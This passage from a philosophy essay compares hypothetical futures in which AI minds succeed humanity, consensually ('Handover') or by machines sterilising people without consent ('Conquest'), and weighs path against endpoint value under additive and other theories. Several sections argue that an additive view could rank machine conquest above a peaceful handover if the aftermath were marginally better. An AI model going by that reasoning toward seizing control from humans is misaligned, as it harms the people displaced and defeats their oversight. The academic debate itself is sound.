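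But even a comfortable end can harm the last generations. In *A good exit*, Handfield treats a generation's well-being as *w* = *p* + *s*, where *p* is the private goods its members produce and enjoy among themselves, and *s* is the shared goods they gain when later generations carry on their projects. Handfield thinks these later generations must continue our culture but need not belong to our species. If unrelated aliens happened to achieve what we had hoped our descendants would, we would not benefit.

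On this model, the last people in Handover are better off than the last people in Asteroid, because somebody takes up their work. An additive theorist can count this difference in well-being. We can remove the difference by giving the last people in Asteroid more enjoyable lives, with *p* at 6 and *s* at 0, while those in Handover have *p* at 5 and *s* at 1.

The machines in Conquest still wrong everybody, because they make people infertile without asking. If everyone had agreed, Conquest would have become a version of Handover. If the infertility had been an accident, Conquest would have been much closer to Asteroid, except that the minds who took over would know whose world it had been. Once we take away the killing and the wrong, Conquest has no distinctive features.

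The dead may also be wronged. Kaczmarek and Beard's *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* applies its argument about wasted sacrifices even to a unanimous decision to die out. That argument is much more persuasive when nobody comes afterwards. The successors in Handover enjoy the peace earlier people fought for and the knowledge they worked for, and may use both better than human heirs would have. Only someone who made a sacrifice specifically for human heirs would have a clear complaint.

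That leaves doubt about the end state. Many people would prefer Enhancement because they suspect that machines built in a few years won't be conscious, or won't stay kind. The four histories rule this out by stipulation, but a reader can accept that without quite believing it. One way to check is to reverse the doubt and suppose that the minds in Handover are certainly conscious, while some philosophers suspect that uploading produces only unconscious copies. Anyone who then switches to preferring Handover was worried about the result rather than the route.

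With these differences removed, Handover and the harmless Asteroid still differ in one respect. In Handover, the final minds learned their first songs from people and started from people's half-finished proofs, whereas in Asteroid they have equally good songs and proofs of their own. We could even suppose that, by an absurd coincidence, the strangers' songs match ours word for word. Someone who still prefers Handover cares about the connection itself, as Velleman cares whether the politician's toil led to his success.

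This preference may be less impartial than it seems. Somebody on another planet composed the strangers' songs, and perhaps others died so that their descendants could sing them. If only one of the two kinds of mind can survive, each history continues one people's work and cuts off another's, and it is hard to see why a neutral judge should prefer ours. Finneron-Burns uses a distinction from Bernard Williams to make a similar point about human bodies. It may not matter to the cosmos who has humanity's abilities, but it can matter to us, because we feel kinship with our own kind. Handfield also thinks that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial, and that they are strongest for the generations whose projects would otherwise stop.

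A neutral judge could recognise a difference between Handover and Asteroid only if the strangers have no past, perhaps because a freak accident assembled them from dust. In Handover a tradition then continues, while in Asteroid one tradition stops and a new one begins from nothing. Someone with a relational view can prefer Handover here without favouring anyone's relatives. I suspect many people would share that preference, but it is much weaker than the horror they felt at first.

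### Speed and path

How fast a history goes is separate from what happens in it. Enhancement takes five centuries and Handover less than one, so people who prefer Enhancement may think they value slowness when they could instead value what happens along the way. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord mentions the idea of treating humanity's situation as a point in a space whose dimensions include technology, coordination and wisdom. A history is then a path through that space, and two histories can follow the same path at different speeds.

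A fast change can preserve almost everything. If a whole town uploaded in a single summer, its people could keep their memories, friends and language. The choir could still meet on Thursdays, and the physicists could go back to the problem they were working on in the spring.

Another town changes over a thousand years. Each generation passes on 95 per cent of the songs, customs and skills it inherited and takes the rest of its culture from machines. Hardly anybody notices the difference between one generation and the next, but after 40 generations only 13 per cent of what the first generation had is left (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). If the lost parts were worth keeping, the town that changed in a summer has the better history on the conservationist account. It also has the better history on the narrative and unfinished-business views if people in the slow town gradually stopped working on anything their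 parents had started.

Slowness itself also seems to have no value. Masny's comparison of science finished in fifty years with science finished in five thousand has already cast doubt on it. Handfield compares two histories of a species. In one, a population about the size of New York's lives for a short time, and in the other, a population about the size of Swindon's lives for much longer. Each life in one history has an equally good counterpart in the other, and Handfield sees no reason to prefer either history. He also thinks that valuing a longer period of progress for its own sake would make a fetish of the slope. It would be odd to wish that chemists had taken longer to discover the elements so that progress would last longer.

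On some views, a slow handover would be worse than a quick one. Handfield quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who says many of us think Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his last fights, which fell far below his best. If the same is true of our species, five centuries in which unenhanced people produce lesser work beside increasingly brilliant machines might make human history worse than a quick handover would. Handfield doesn't find this sort of perfectionism very plausible. It is also harsh, since few people would tell a retired boxer who still enjoys sparring that he is spoiling his career.

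A handover may also seem fast to people but slow to their successors. If artificial minds think a thousand times faster than people, a handover that takes ten years for people gives the successors ten thousand years of thought to study, argue about and change human culture.

Some kinds of continuity do take time. A child needs years to learn a language from her parents, and people often have to live with a new custom before they can tell whether it suits them. A path that includes these things can't be very short for biological humans. The reason to slow down is that these things need the time, so a century of delay in which nobody teaches or learns anything would be no improvement.

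### One century against a billion years

Even if the path matters, it may matter very little compared with what follows. Ord's framework makes this easy to see. He draws the history of humanity as a curve. Its height *v*(*t*) is the value of humanity at time *t*, and the area under it is the value of the whole. For a future that lasts a time τ at an average height v̄, the total is

V = v̄ × τ.

All else being equal, a future that lasts a thousand times as long is a thousand times as good. Ord doesn't discount value merely because it comes later.

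The height of the curve can include knowledge, works of art and equality at a given time, as well as happiness. But Ord assumes that value is roughly quantitative, so that it makes sense to add it up, and that every contribution can be dated. The second assumption excludes relational value as Moore and Velleman understand it, because the value of earned success belongs to no particular moment. Ord also says that the framework doesn't cover parts of morality unrelated to value, such as unbreakable rules. It therefore can't be used to decide whether a conquest is permissible.

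If the transition takes 100 years and the aftermath lasts a billion, the transition takes up about one ten-millionth of the time. At 20 points a century, the aftermath is worth 200 million points. The first century of Handover is worth 55 points more than the first century of Conquest. So if the conquerors' aftermath were worth 20.00001 points a century instead of 20, it would gain 100 points over the billion years, and Conquest would be the better history.

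The additive view therefore ranks histories almost as the endpoint-only view does whenever their aftermaths differ at all. The two views still disagree when the aftermaths are exactly equal in value, because the additive view then ranks the histories by their transitions. They also disagree about duration. A thousand years at 20 and a billion years at 20 end in the same state, but the second is a million times better on the additive view.

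Speed makes little difference on this scale either, and the framework doesn't always favour arriving early. Suppose people can hand over now or wait five centuries at their present level of 5. Ord calls moving the whole future to an earlier date an advancement. If the history will end on a fixed date, say when the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, handing over now replaces five centuries at 5 with five more at 20. The gain is (20 − 5) × 5 = 75. But the successors might bring about their own end, for example by inventing a weapon, which they would do sooner if they started sooner. Then everything, including the end, happens five centuries earlier, and handing over now just removes five centuries at 5, a loss of 25.

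Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. Whether a quick handover adds value thus depends on what will eventually bring history to an end, which advocates of progress seldom discuss.

Both 75 and −25 are tiny beside 200 million. If a failed handover is worth nothing, waiting five centuries is worthwhile provided it lowers the chance of failure by more than about four in ten million. Ord similarly argues that, for a species with a million years ahead of it, reaching every later stage a year earlier is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future, and he thinks the latter is much easier to achieve. So an additive theorist may well recommend a slow and careful transition,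 but only for the sake of what follows. By the same reasoning, she would have to prefer a conquest if it made a good aftermath even slightly more likely.

On the additive view, a loss of culture can be enormous if it lasts. Ord calls a fixed improvement at every later time a "gain", and one of his examples is saving a work of art whose value is proportional to how long it lasts. A language that adds only 0.001 points a century would add 10,000 over the billion years, far more than the 55-point difference between the first centuries of Conquest and Handover. But then the end states are no longer equally good, because one has the language and the other has nothing to match it, so the additive theorist is still judging the aftermath and not the path.

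### How much the path could weigh

Suppose instead that the path has value of its own, up to a limit. The best possible connection between people and their successors adds 1,000 points, a generous allowance equal to fifty centuries of flourishing, and a complete break adds none. Handover is then better than the harmless Asteroid when their aftermaths are equal. But if the strangers' lives were worth 20.0002 points a century instead of 20, their aftermath would gain 2,000 points and Asteroid would be better.

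Bounded values have this problem in any very long future. The value of finishing science is bounded, as Knutzen says. On Handfield's model, the shared goods that people would get from having heirs are also bounded if each person can gain only so much, because the number of people who ever lived is finite. Similarly, Handfield thinks conservative reasons won't grow much stronger over time, whereas the reasons for ending the species will become very strong once all future lives are certain to be wretched. He concludes that in the distant future the conservative reasons "will be swamped".

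Handfield also tries to show that some of these values are tiny to begin with. In his example, a meteorite kills everyone and destroys every work of art. In another version, the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence survive for some years longer, but one person gets a hard kick in the shins before the end. Handfield can't believe that saving the paintings would be worth the kick. Many readers will agree, but nobody is left to look at the paintings, so we can learn little from the case about a handover to successors who would look after the art and argue about it.

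A value that only breaks ties may still matter more often than these figures suggest. Two futures that each last a billion years will never be exactly equal in value, but people may have no idea which route leads to the better one. If they judge a bad surprise equally likely on each route, the expected values are the same and the choice can depend on the path. But this holds only while they have no evidence favoring either route. With 200 million points at stake, a difference of one in 100,000 in the chance of success is worth 2,000 points, twice the most that the path can add.

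Someone who finds this unacceptable could make the value of the path proportional to the value of the aftermath. If the successors' world is worth 10 per cent less because it began with a conquest, the conquest subtracts 20 million points, and no small improvement can make up for that. But this makes the crime worse the longer the successors flourish. A child born 900 million years later would add less to the value of history because of what happened to people she has never heard of. Anyone who thought the bonus for unbroken progress gave the ancient Egyptians too much influence has even more reason to object to this.

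Another option is to cap the value of the aftermath. Suppose the first million years are worth 500 points, the next million 250, the next 125 and so on, so that the total never reaches 1,000. A path worth up to 100 points could then outweigh quite large differences in how well the successors live. But everything after the first ten million years would be worth less than one point in total, even though the minds alive then would be just as happy as the first ones. Ord's framework rules out this kind of diminishing value because it would make what a later period adds depend on how much good had come before.

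A more radical answer is that some losses can't be offset. *Well-Being and Time* denies that we can infer the value of a life from the amount of momentary well-being in it. Someone who thinks the same of histories could add that some events spoil a history so badly that no amount of later happiness makes up for them. If the killing of humanity were a loss of this kind, we wouldn't need to compare 55 points with 200 million. The claim that some losses can't be offset may be even more attractive for histories than for lives, because the victims of Conquest don't benefit from the next billion years.

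Yet the fact that nobody can compensate the victims does not imply that nothing could outweigh their deaths. If nothing could, Conquest followed by a billion happy years is worse than Handover followed by a single happy century and a painless end. Some people will accept that, but the implication for risk is harder to accept. People would have to refuse a handover that had one chance in a trillion of turning into a conquest, however good it would otherwise be, as long as refusing carried no such risk.

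On a weaker reading, a conquest prevents a history from being good as a whole but doesn't make it worse than every history without one. Solon could refuse to call Croesus happy without thinking him worse off than every beggar in Athens. This reading avoids the problem about risk and fits how people talk about a prosperous country built on a massacre. But human history already includes massacres, slavery and the destruction of whole peoples. If one such event is enough to spoil it, no route from here can make the whole history good, and on this reading the spoiling gives people no reason to choose one route over another.
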